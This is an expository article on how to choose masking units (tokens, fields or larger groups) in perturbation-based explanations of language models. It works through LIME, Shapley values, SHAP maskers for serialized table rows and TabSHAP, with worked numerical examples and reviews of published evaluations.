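# Choosing What to Mask: Tokens, Fields and Larger Units in Perturbation-Based Explanations of Language Models

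## What is a masking unit, and why does someone have to choose it?

Perturbation-based explanation methods are used to find which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depends on. An analyst removes part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. After enough runs, each part has a numerical score for its influence on that output. The analyst needs no access to the model's internals, so these methods work on any language model that accepts text and returns an answer, but the analyst does need a list of parts to remove. A masking unit is one part on that list, which the analyst removes or keeps as a whole and which receives one score.

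*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the LIME method, separates the parts of the input that an explanation is about from the features that the model computes with. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers that nobody can read, while the explanation concerns the presence or absence of words. This separation keeps explanations legible, but it means that whoever runs the method has to choose the parts, because the model does not supply them.

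### Tokens, and a table row written as text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the sentence "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens: "Is", " this", " the", " Kr", "usty", " Kr", "ab" and "?". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and here "No" is the most likely, at about 36%. A language model is therefore a classifier with a very large number of classes, and an analyst can remove parts of the question to see how the probability of one class, such as "No", changes.

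Tables also reach a language model as text, and writing a row out as text is called serialization. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) separate column names and values with colons, so that a row begins "age:50 workclass:private". Each column name with its value is a field. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) lists other formats, including "age = 39, education = Bachelor", a version with the column names disguised as x₁ and x₂, a Markdown table and an HTML table. The format affects how easy it is to remove a field. In the colon format a field is one unbroken string, but a Markdown table has the column names in one line and the values in another, so removing a field means cutting in two places.

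The table shows four ways to split the short row "age:50 workclass:private education:masters". The token boundaries are illustrative because they vary between tokenizers.

| Granularity | Units | Number of units | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | age / : / 50 / work / class / : / private / education / : / mas / ters | 11 | 2,048 |
| Values | 50 / private / masters | 3 | 8 |
| Fields | age:50 / workclass:private / education:masters | 3 | 8 |
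| Groups of fields | age:50 / workclass:private education:masters | 2 | 4 |

In the second line of the table, the column names always stay in the text. Some text stays in every case. For instance, Chaudhary and colleagues never remove the instruction that surrounds the row.

These cuts differ in what they measure, not only in resolution. Removing "50" and keeping "age:" tests how the model responds to a blank age. Removing "age:50" tests how it responds to a row that doesn't mention age. Removing work class and education together yields one score for the pair, which can't be divided between them. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, write that the representation "defines the question that the explanation answers", and they complain that researchers commonly take it as given or reuse an earlier one without much thought.

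For most other data, analysts have a customary unit that works well enough. They usually divide images into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object in *RISE* that super-pixels may miss the regions that matter, and they score single pixels instead. They still mask in coarse cells with blurred edges, because masking pixels independently can make the model's confidence jump for tiny changes and creates far too many possible masks. An ordinary tabular model takes a fixed list of columns that people mostly understand, so the column is the unit, though an analyst may group a numerical column into ranges such as age bands.

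A serialized row can be divided into the columns defined by the person who made the table or into the tokens the language model processes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists what counts as a feature as an open problem for large language models, with sub-tokens, tokens, spans, sentences, documents, system prompts and retrieved context as candidates. Its checklist for published explanations also includes the unit, because scores over tokens, words and domain variables are not directly comparable unless the author states how the pieces were grouped.

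### Four choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ in three choices: how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarize each feature's influence. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. Their framework assumes that the model's features are already defined, such as a patient's age. When a table row is serialized as text, an analyst must first make a fourth choice, which is what unit to mask.

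The removal rule specifies what, if anything, replaces a masked unit. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) lists several: deleting the token or word, replacing its embedding with zeros, substituting a special mask token, or averaging the model's predictions over possible replacements. Sokol and Flach point out that text classifiers accept inputs of any length, which makes deletion possible, whereas an image model needs some colour in place of a removed pixel.

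The meaning of a score depends on what replaces the masked unit. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) recommends substitutes that keep the sentence natural, such as another city for "Palm Coast". If the substitute is Seattle, the score measures the effect of naming Palm Coast rather than Seattle, not the effect of naming a city at all. The choice of unit also limits which replacement rules are available. Other rows of the table can supply another age for "age:50", but they have no natural substitute for the fragment "mas".

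The output score is the single number that the analyst tracks. For classification, it is usually the probability of one class. For longer outputs, Miglani and colleagues use the log probability of a chosen text, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Some companies do not release these probabilities. An analyst can still record whether the model's top answer changes, but this misses any shift too small to change that answer. For free text, the analyst can also measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

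### From queries to scores

The last choice is the method that turns many queries into one score per unit. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, the units are the three fields of the row above, and deletion is the removal rule. With three units there are eight coalitions, meaning sets of units left in the input. These are invented probabilities for all of them:

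| Fields left in the row | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| age | 0.50 |
| workclass | 0.24 |
| education | 0.60 |
| age, workclass | 0.62 |
| age, education | 0.70 |
| workclass, education | 0.74 |
| all three | 0.80 |

A unit's leave-one-out score is the drop in the output score when only that unit is masked. For age it is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06, for work class 0.10 and for education 0.18. This takes one query per unit plus one for the full row. The weakness of this score is that it can understate the effect of a unit that overlaps with another. Age alone raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50, yet it gets the lowest score because education makes most of the same difference and is still present when age is masked.

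The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, deals with such overlaps by averaging. Start from the empty row, add the fields one at a time in some order, and credit each field with the change it brings. Then average over all orders. In the two orders where age comes first it adds 0.30. It adds 0.38 when it comes second after work class, 0.10 when it comes second after education, and 0.06 in the two orders where it comes last. The average of the six numbers is 0.20. Work class gets 0.09 and education 0.31, and the three add up to 0.60, exactly the distance from the empty row to the full one. With *N* for the set of units, *n* for their number and *v(S)* for the output score when only the units in *S* remain, the value of unit *i* is

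$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*. An exact calculation needs every coalition, so each extra unit doubles the number of queries. With more than a few units, analysts use a sample instead.

LIME uses the same kind of data to fit a linear model that predicts the original model's outputs from which units are present (1) or masked (0). Inputs closer to the original get more weight in the fit. Each unit's coefficient is its score, and Ribeiro and colleagues limit how many units can have one to keep the explanation understandable. If each missing field halves an input's weight, fitting the eight probabilities gives scores of 0.17 for age, 0.11 for work class and 0.28 for education. With equal weights, the scores are 0.21, 0.10 and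 0.32. LIME's scores get closer to those from leave-one-out as the weights shift further towards rows with few missing fields.

| Method | age:50 | workclass:private | education:masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing field | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) connected the last two methods by showing that a particular set of weights makes the linear fit return the Shapley values exactly. It also proved that, among explanations that add up one score per unit, only the Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores and a base value sum to the model's output, an absent unit gets a score of zero, and a unit's score does not fall if the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much to every coalition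 as before.

The uniqueness theorem applies to a given translation of ones and zeros into actual inputs, and that translation includes the choice of unit, so the theorem doesn't establish a single correct explanation. Splitting the same row into eleven tokens gives another unique set of Shapley values, in which the scores of the tokens inside "age:50" need not add up to 0.20.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) introduced what is now the usual token-level method. It treats the tokens of a prompt as units, deletes random selections of them, and measures how similar the model's response is to its response to the full prompt. A token's score, used in place of the Shapley value, is the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain it minus the average over those that do not.

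### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness and plausibility help to decide whether to trust such scores. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and keep it strictly apart from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Unit scores are faithful to the extent that they match the effects that parts of the input have on the model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is persuasive and wrong, which is possibly the worst combination. The distinction matters for the choice of unit because a list of whole fields reads better than a list of word fragments, which makes it more plausible, but its faithfulness still needs to be tested. They also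 want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find some input where it fails.

Stability is how little the scores change when they should not change. One form is stability across repeated runs, because an analyst who samples coalitions at random gets somewhat different scores each time. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) estimates the distribution of each feature's scores over repeated runs and measures how much these distributions overlap. When two features' distributions overlap heavily, their order is partly due to chance. The three-field example has no such noise as long as the model is deterministic, because the analyst can query all eight coalitions.

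The other form of stability concerns small changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity, the largest change in the scores when the input moves within a fixed distance. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this is awkward for text because text is discrete. An age can go from 50 to 51, but "private" has no obvious neighbour.

The usual test of faithfulness is the deletion curve, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for images along with the insertion curve. A deletion curve plots the model's output score against the fraction of units removed, in order of attribution score from highest to lowest. If the units with the highest attribution scores are the ones the model relies on, the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and adds units in the same order, so a large area is good.

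In the example, deleting the units one at a time in the Shapley order (education, age, work class) lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.62, 0.24 and 0.20. The leave-one-out order (education, work class, age) lowers it to 0.62, 0.50 and 0.20. The areas under these deletion curves are 0.45 and 0.54, and lower is better, so the Shapley order does better. The insertion areas are 0.60 and 0.61, and higher is better, so leave-one-out does very slightly better. Both curves depend only on the order of the units, so they can't be used to check whether the sizes of the scores are right.

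A curve also needs its own unit and removal rule. It has four points with three fields and twelve with eleven tokens, so a comparison between a field-level and a token-level explanation depends on what the tester removes at each step. Removing parts of an input can also leave the model with something unlike anything in its training, and the model may change its output simply because the input is strange, a difficulty that Sarpong and Commey trace to work on image models by Hooker and colleagues. The curve then drops steeply, but the drop is weak evidence of which parts of the original input the model was using.

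## What goes wrong when a field is masked token by token?

If an analyst deletes one digit of a number, what remains is usually another valid number, and the model treats it like any other, so a masked row can mislead even when it looks normal. Burton and Al Moubayed (2023), in *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, studied this and several related problems that arise when an analyst applies a tool built for prose to a table row. They tested BERT and three similar models, which are small by current standards and learned language mainly by guessing masked words. Their measurements are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the faulty inputs they describe do not depend on model size.

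The tool was SHAP, the software library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work on Shapley values. A SHAP component called a masker turns each coalition into an input the model can accept. The table masker replaces absent values with values from other rows, while the text masker replaces each absent word piece with a mask token. A table row already written out as text goes to the text masker, which cannot distinguish column names, values and separators.

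### Broken numbers

One of Burton and Al Moubayed's examples comes from a film database:

> Year: 2010 | Runtime (Minutes): 98 | Rating: 6.8 | Votes 157499

After SHAP removes one group of neighbouring tokens, the row has a runtime of 8 minutes:

> Year: 2010 | Runtime (Minutes): 8 | Votes 157499

The 8 is the last digit of the rating, not of 98. The rating has disappeared along with its column name, so the removed group must have run from "98" to "6.". The score for this group mixes the effects of a missing rating and a false runtime, and the analyst can't separate the two afterwards.

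How bad this is depends on how the tokens are removed. Burton and Al Moubayed print the shortened row as if the tokens had been deleted, although they say the text masker leaves a mask token in the gap. A mask token followed by an 8 at least shows that something is missing, whereas deletion leaves no sign. Deletion is a common choice for the many current language models that have no mask token. Chaudhary and colleagues argue for masking whole fields with a similar example, in which "Age: 50" loses its 5 and becomes "Age: 0", but they did not measure how often this happens. The frequency depends partly on the tokenizer. One that keeps "50" as a single token cannot turn it into 0, but it may still split a long number such as 157499.

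When a number breaks in this way, the score no longer measures what the analyst wanted to know. Masking the "5" in "50" leaves "0", so the score for the "5" compares the model's output for a fifty-year-old with its output for a newborn. If the model predicts income, that difference may be very large, but it is a poor measure of how much the model relied on the person's age.

### Fragments that give the value away

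Words have the opposite problem, because masking one token can leave too much of the value visible. In another of Burton and Al Moubayed's examples, a pet's record begins "Pet: Cocker Spaniel", and the text masker hides only "Spaniel". The remaining "Cocker" still identifies the breed fairly well, especially to a model trained to fill such gaps.

In an invented example, a model gives some outcome a probability of 0.70 with the full breed name "Cocker Spaniel", 0.68 with "Cocker" alone, 0.66 with "Spaniel" alone and 0.40 with neither. The full name raises the probability by 0.30, but the leave-one-out scores of its two words are only 0.04 and 0.02, because either word alone has nearly the same effect as both. Their Shapley values, 0.16 and 0.14, do add up to 0.30. But a ranking of tokens by Shapley value would still place both words below a one-token field with a value of 0.20, even though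 the breed matters more than that field.

### Scores for text that never changes

Column names, colons and separators are the same in every row, so they cannot explain why the model treats two rows differently, but the text masker still scores them. Burton (2024) measured how much of the total score this fixed text, the template, receives in his doctoral thesis, *Natural Language and Multimodal Text-Tabular Explanations using Large Language Models and SHAP*. For a model that predicts whether a film is a drama, the plot description had the highest average score. Template text took the next seven places, starting with the text around the description. For every field except the description, the name and punctuation scored higher than the value.

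The pattern extended beyond films. On four of nine datasets, the templates of the table columns had a higher total score than the values in those columns. One of the four, a news dataset, is weak evidence, because the models that read its rows as text performed so badly that Burton left them out of most other comparisons. Looking for causes, Burton found that a field's length made no clear difference to its template's score. Fields with important values tended to have important templates, but the strength of this link varied a lot between datasets.

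This may happen because the Shapley value splits joint effects equally. In the invented income model from the previous section, the field "age:50" alone raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50. If the field's name alone raises it to 0.22 and its value alone to 0.25, then 0.23 of the 0.30 increase requires both. Each part gets half of that 0.23 plus its own effect, so the name gets 0.135 and the value 0.165. A column name can thus get nearly half the credit for a field even though it is the same in every row.

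Burton calls it invalid to ask what would happen if the template were absent, which is the question behind these scores. That is right for someone who wants to know why this film counts as a drama, since every film in the dataset has a runtime column. But the question is reasonable for someone designing the prompt, because the column names are part of the model's input and different wording might change its answers.

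### Groups that cross from one field into the next

The film example also shows that masking larger units does not solve the problem if their boundaries are in the wrong places. SHAP removed a group of tokens longer than a field, and the damage came from where the group began and ended.

SHAP forms these groups to save queries. Its partition explainer arranges the tokens in a tree and masks whole branches together. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for units that belong to groups. For text, SHAP builds the tree by joining neighbouring tokens, giving priority to those that belong to the same word or have no punctuation between them. This rule suits sentences but does not account for fields. A decimal point is also punctuation, which may be why the tree split 6.8. In the film explanation that Burton and Al Moubayed show, the grouping split every numeric field.

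### Masking first and writing the text afterwards

Burton and Al Moubayed's remedy is a new masker that works on the row before anyone turns it into text. For the pet's record, which also contains an age and a free-text note, it works as follows:

1. The masker receives the record as separate fields. It keeps each table field whole and splits only the note into tokens.
2. The explainer chooses a coalition. It might keep the age and most of the note, but leave out the breed and the word "nose".
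3. The masker replaces "nose" with a mask token. For the breed, it draws on 100 background rows chosen at random from the training data, which gives 100 versions of the record with the breeds from those rows.
4. A small wrapper function writes each version out as text, with all column names and separators in place.
5. The model processes all the versions, and the explainer uses the average output as the output score for that coalition.

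With *f* for the model's output, *T* for the function that writes a record as text, *x(S)* for the parts of the record in coalition *S*, with mask tokens for any missing words, and *r(b)* for the table values that background row *b* supplies, the output score is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} f\bigl(T(x(S),\, r(b))\bigr)$$

The column names are present in every version, so they cannot receive a score. A runtime can only be replaced by another film's runtime. In the grouping tree, table fields now join according to how strongly they correlate, while words still join their neighbours. The two kinds meet only at the top, so no group can contain part of a number and part of a sentence.

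The masker has its own drawbacks. Each coalition can now take 100 queries instead of one. Background values are also chosen without regard to the values that remain, so realistic values may form an unrealistic combination, such as a short film with the revenue of a blockbuster. The words inside a free-text field can still be masked one token at a time, which can break up phrases.

### How far the two maskers disagree

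To see how much the choice of masker matters, Burton and Al Moubayed trained four text models (BERT, DeBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa) on nine datasets that mix table columns with free text. Some of their systems, called all-text models, received the whole row as text. Others were ensembles, which combined a text model for the free text with a conventional model for the table columns. For each dataset, they explained the same 100 test rows every time. They summed the token scores within each field and ranked the fields by the absolute value of the total.

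Burton and Al Moubayed compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of fields that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On the same all-text models, the mean tau between the old and new maskers' rankings was 0.46, so about 73% of pairs were in the same order. When they changed the text model and kept everything else the same, the mean tau was between 0.69 and 0.75. On these figures, the masker affects the ranking more than the text model does.

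That comparison overstates the gap, because the figures for changing the text model include the ensembles. An ensemble keeps the same kind of table model whichever text model it uses, so its rankings stay more similar. In Burton's breakdown by dataset, the average tau between text models is about 0.62 when only the all-text models are counted. (The thesis prints identical figures for the two maskers, apparently by mistake, but those for product reviews fit only the new one.) This is still higher than 0.46, but by much less.

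Agreement between maskers also varied widely across datasets. The table leaves out the news dataset because the all-text models were too weak on it to be worth explaining.

| Prediction task | Table fields | Text fields | Tau between the maskers (range over four models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape variety of a wine | 2 | 3 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Salary range of a job | 1 | 5 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Fake job posting or not | 2 | 3 | 0.56 to 0.72 |
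| Kickstarter project funded or not | 6 | 3 | 0.35 to 0.50 |
| Film is a drama or not | 7 | 1 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| Airbnb price | 35 | 5 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Sentiment of a product review | 1 | 1 | 0.12 to 0.62 |
| Toxic comment or not | 29 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.10 |

Apart from the product reviews, where there are only two fields to rank, the maskers agree less when there are more table columns. This would be expected if token-level masking damages table columns in particular, but the statistic may also contribute. Tau gives a pair of fields with scores near zero as much weight as a pair at the top, although the order of the near-zero fields is close to arbitrary. For toxic comments, both maskers rank the comment first on average, and Burton suspects that the models ignored many of the 29 columns.

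A more basic difficulty is that the new masker changes several things at once. It masks whole fields instead of tokens, replaces them with values from other rows instead of mask tokens, protects the template and builds a different tree. The gap in tau therefore can't be attributed to granularity alone. Isolating granularity would require masking whole fields and single tokens with the same removal rule on the same models, which the study didn't do.

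Disagreement between the rankings also doesn't show which is better. Burton and Al Moubayed compared the maskers' consistency on the fake job postings. They trained DistilRoBERTa four times with different random seeds, explained 1,000 rows with each copy, and trained a linear classifier to predict which of two copies an explanation came from. The consistency score is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance. The new masker scored 0.853 and the old one 0.659, which correspond to classifier accuracies of about 57% and 67%. This result favours the new masker, but it rests on one dataset and one model. It is also ambiguous, because the copies may work differently, in which case faithful explanations should differ too. In a more practical test in the thesis, Burton retrained the models with the fields in order of importance. Neither masker's ranking clearly improved performance.

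### Text fields against table fields

Burton and Al Moubayed also asked whether models rely more on free text or on table columns. For each explained row, they subtracted the median score of the table fields from the median score of the text fields. With the new masker, the average difference was 0.15 for all-text models, −0.06 for ensembles that feed the table columns in twice, and −0.03 for ensembles that give the text model a weight of a quarter. They conclude that turning everything into text shifts importance towards the text fields. With the old masker, which masks token by token, the difference for all-text models was 0.08, so an analyst using it would have seen about half of this shift.

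The values behind these averages vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.29 for the all-text models under the new and old maskers. The new masker also removes words from text fields but replaces a table value with another plausible one, which may change the model's output less. This difference could inflate the scores of text fields in every system. It matters less for comparing the systems, since they were all explained with the same masker.

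The preference for text isn't universal either. *Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals* (Burton, Farrell and colleagues) applied the masker to veterinary records that combine clinicians' notes with table entries. In the thesis version, both all-text models relied most on the animal's age, a table field.

### Newer measurements on large models

Analysts still score word fragments and combine the scores afterwards. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses SHAP on subword tokens as a baseline and then adds the scores within each word. This makes the output easier to read, but the scores still come from running the model on text with partly masked words.

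Punctuation still receives scores in newer models, though this depends on the format. In worked examples from *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025), the month that answered a question about a table received a high score whether the table was in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or in a dictionary format of names and values. The LaTeX formatting tags received almost no score, but in the dictionary version, brackets, separators and punctuation often received scores.

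The most detailed figures come from *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), which has since been expanded to cover recent open-weight models. Mohammadi asked language models, in prose, to choose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Each word was a unit, replaced by a placeholder when masked, and the output score was the log-odds of answering "A". For the model Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the total credit, ignoring sign. The other 45 pieces of the prompt received the rest, and the highest single score went to the letter "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B. Across 16 versions of the question, the median share for the prices and times in the four models ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B.

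Part of this is real sensitivity to wording and layout. When Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the flight question, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. A score for a separator or an instruction can therefore reflect a real effect on the model. Masking word by word also contributes. Removing one price from the complete question shifted the answer by several times that price's Shapley value, because the Shapley value also averages over prompts in which most other words are missing and a lone price means little.

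Mohammadi's checks also come closer to isolating the effect of granularity than Burton and Al Moubayed's comparison does. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the prices and times received a median of 19.1% of the credit when each word was its own unit. This share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when the replacement or the output score changed. Grouping words into larger units raised it, because a value that shares a unit with its neighbours takes their credit, and positive and negative effects cancel within a unit. Even when all the other words formed one unit, that unit kept more than a third of the credit. A flight question is not a serialized row, but both contain a few values inside fixed wording, and in the flight questions the choice of unit clearly changed how much credit the values received.

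### Meanings carried by several tokens

Masking single tokens can also cause problems in prose that has no fields, because it can destroy meaning that depends on several words together. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that this undermines LIME on text. Deleting words at random can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", which is unlike the sentences the classifier learned from. They expect the problem to be worst where meaning depends on combinations of words, as in toxic language or grammar.

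Mihaila and colleagues keep LIME's linear fit but change how the gaps are filled. For each pattern of masked words, a large language model writes one complete sentence that leaves the unmasked words unchanged. Each explanation uses 20 of these sentences. In half of them, the language model must choose replacements that preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half, replacements that push towards a different label. They tested the method with BERT classifiers on 150 short texts, 50 for each of three tasks, and compared the word scores with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The table gives the chance that a marked word outscores an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 for random scores. Integrated Gradients needs access to the classifier's internals, and LLiMe has a language model paraphrase the text freely.

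| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP with a token tree | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM comes first on every task, but its huge margin over LIME needs careful interpretation. Broken sentences should add noise, which would pull LIME's results towards 0.5. A result of 0.255 means LIME systematically ranked the marked words low, which suggests another cause, perhaps how the comparison treated positive and negative scores. LIME-LLM's lead over SHAP, which also removes tokens, is between 0.05 and 0.15. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-scored words are the marked ones, SHAP did slightly better than LIME-LLM on sentiment.

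Agreement with annotators also measures plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, more than faithfulness. The language model that fills the gaps has learned which words usually make a sentence positive or hateful, and its instructions specify the target label. The scores could partly reflect those learned associations, whether or not the classifier relies on the same words.

LIME-LLM still masks and scores individual tokens, so its results support using better replacements but not masking larger units. Fluent replacements also would not fix the problem with masking a table row token by token. If the masked token is the 5 in "age:50", a language model can replace it with an 8. "age:80" is fluent, but the analyst still gets a score for one digit of an age.

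## How does masking whole fields work?

In TabSHAP, Chaudhary and colleagues remove each field of a serialized row as a whole, which keeps numbers intact. They use TokenSHAP's sampling procedure but change the unit removed and the output score.

### From a row to class probabilities

Chaudhary and colleagues format the row so that its fields are easy to mask. They convert numbers to integers, put text values in lower case and replace the spaces inside them with underscores. Spaces then occur only between fields, so a program that splits "age:50 workclass:private education:masters" at the spaces gets one field per piece. Converting to integers drops the decimals, so a film rating of 6.8 would become 6.

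To mask a field, the program removes its name, colon and value without replacing them. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

The model answers in words, but the method needs a probability for each class. The same answer can begin with several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" or " yes" with a space in front. Chaudhary and colleagues take the ten most probable next tokens, add up the probabilities of those that stand for each class, and divide each sum by the total for all classes. If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.48 and the "no" tokens 0.12, "yes" gets 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

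Pooling keeps capitalization from affecting the scores, but dividing by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" can hide that the model has stopped answering the question. With most fields missing, the "yes" tokens might have a total probability of only 0.04 and the "no" tokens 0.01, yet "yes" would still score 0.80.

### Comparing two sets of probabilities

The output score measures how close the class probabilities for a masked row are to those for the full row. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions, *P* and *Q*, with their average *M*:

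$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no class in common. TabSHAP divides by ln 2 and subtracts the result from 1:

$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}},P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

An output score of 1 therefore means that removing the fields outside *S* did not change the output. In the invented income model from the first section, the full row has a probability of 0.80. Removing age lowers it to 0.74, for an output score of 0.996, and removing education lowers it to 0.62, for a score of 0.971. The second change in probability is three times as large as the first, but it lowers the score about eight times as far below 1, so small shifts have very little effect on the score.

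The measure also ignores direction. A field can get a high score whether it pushes the model towards its answer or away from it, because removing it changes the probabilities either way. Someone who wants to know which facts counted against a loan applicant would have to look at the class probabilities directly.

TokenSHAP's original output score is cruder for this purpose. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compare the words of two responses, giving rarer words more weight. For one-word answers, that comparison detects a switch from "Yes" to "No" but not a fall in the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.55.

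### Scoring fields from a sample of coalitions

With 14 fields there are 16,383 non-empty coalitions. TabSHAP always queries the 14 that lack a single field and adds others at random. Its sampling ratio of 0.4 would add 6,547, but the total is capped at 800, so it adds only 786. The analyst therefore queries about 5% of the coalitions, plus the full row for comparison. The cap limits the sample for any row with more than ten fields, so the ratio has no effect on those rows.

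A field's raw score is the same difference of averages as in TokenSHAP. With *C* for the sample, *C*₊ for the coalitions that contain field *j*, and *C*₋ for the rest,

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{|C_+|}\sum_{S\in C_+}v(S)-\frac{1}{|C_-|}\sum_{S\in C_-}v(S)$$

The income model is small enough to query every non-empty coalition:

| Fields left in the row | Probability | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| age | 0.50 | 0.927 |
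| workclass | 0.24 | 0.760 |
| education | 0.60 | 0.965 |
| age, workclass | 0.62 | 0.971 |
| age, education | 0.70 | 0.990 |
| workclass, education | 0.74 | 0.996 |
| all three | 0.80 | 1.000 |

The four coalitions with education average 0.988 and the three without it average 0.886, so education scores 0.102. Age scores 0.065. Work class scores −0.029, although adding it raises the probability in every case. Its score is negative because TabSHAP never queries the empty row, whose output score of 0.722 would lower the average for coalitions without work class. Including the empty row would give work class a score of 0.031. With 14 fields the omission hardly matters, because the empty row is only one of 8,192 coalitions without a given field.

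Horovicz and Goldshmidt present this difference of averages as an estimate of the Shapley value, while Chaudhary and colleagues call it a proxy. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a paper on valuing training data, uses the same formula to estimate the Banzhaf value. The two values differ only in how they weight coalitions. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. With 14 fields, 82% of coalitions keep between five and nine fields, so TabSHAP's scores mostly reflect a field's effect when about half of the others are missing.

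The coalitions that lack a single field pull the scores towards leave-one-out scores. A sample of only these coalitions would give exactly the leave-one-out ranking. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested how many random coalitions to add by comparing their estimates with values from all coalitions. Adding a few introduced noise and improved accuracy little, but the estimates were better at ratios of 0.4 and above than at lower ratios. TabSHAP's nominal ratio is also 0.4, but the cap reduces it to about 0.05 for 14 fields. This low ratio matters less than it seems to, because sampling noise depends mainly on the number of coalitions, and 0.4 of the coalitions of a ten-token prompt is only about 400.

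Regression could probably produce more accurate scores from the same queries. Coalitions with and without a given field also differ in their other fields, which adds noise to the difference of averages. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) fits a regression to all the sampled coalitions at once, and this method had the lowest error of the estimators the paper compared at equal sample sizes.

### Rescaling the scores

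Finally, TabSHAP subtracts the lowest raw score from every score and divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one. In the example, age gets 0.42, work class 0 and education 0.58. The order stays the same, but the lowest-scoring field always gets zero, however much the model depends on it.

Rescaling also hides how large the effects are overall. Raw scores of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.013 become 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and so do raw scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13. A row whose fields barely affect the model can therefore get the same explanation as a row whose fields have ten times the effect.

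Rescaled scores from different segmentations are not on the same scale. The average score is 0.071 for 14 fields, but 0.02 if the analyst splits the same row into 50 tokens. Adding up the token scores in each field does not fix this, because rescaling subtracts the lowest raw score from every token. If that score is −0.01, a five-token field gains 0.05 before the division and a two-token field gains only 0.02, so longer fields look more important just because they have more tokens. To compare segmentations, an analyst would need the raw scores.

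### Tests on Adult Income and Heart Disease

Chaudhary and colleagues tested TabSHAP on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on table rows written as text. One dataset, Adult Income, has 48,842 rows and 14 fields, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The other, Heart Disease, has 1,025 rows and 13 fields.

Chaudhary and colleagues compared the deletion curve for TabSHAP's order with those for a random order and an order taken from XGBoost, a conventional model built from many decision trees. The curves show the probability of the class the language model originally predicted. They report that TabSHAP's order was significantly more faithful than the other two, but they publish the curves only as plots, without the areas under them. They also tested two other distance measures in place of the Jensen–Shannon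 divergence, again with whole fields as units.

These baselines are easy to beat because a random order contains no information about the language model and the XGBoost order describes a different model. The baselines did not include a token-level masker, so the experiments do not test the argument for masking whole fields instead of tokens. They show that field-level scores contain some information about this model, but token-level scores might have done as well. The test also deletes whole fields, which would favour field-level scores in a comparison with token-level scores.

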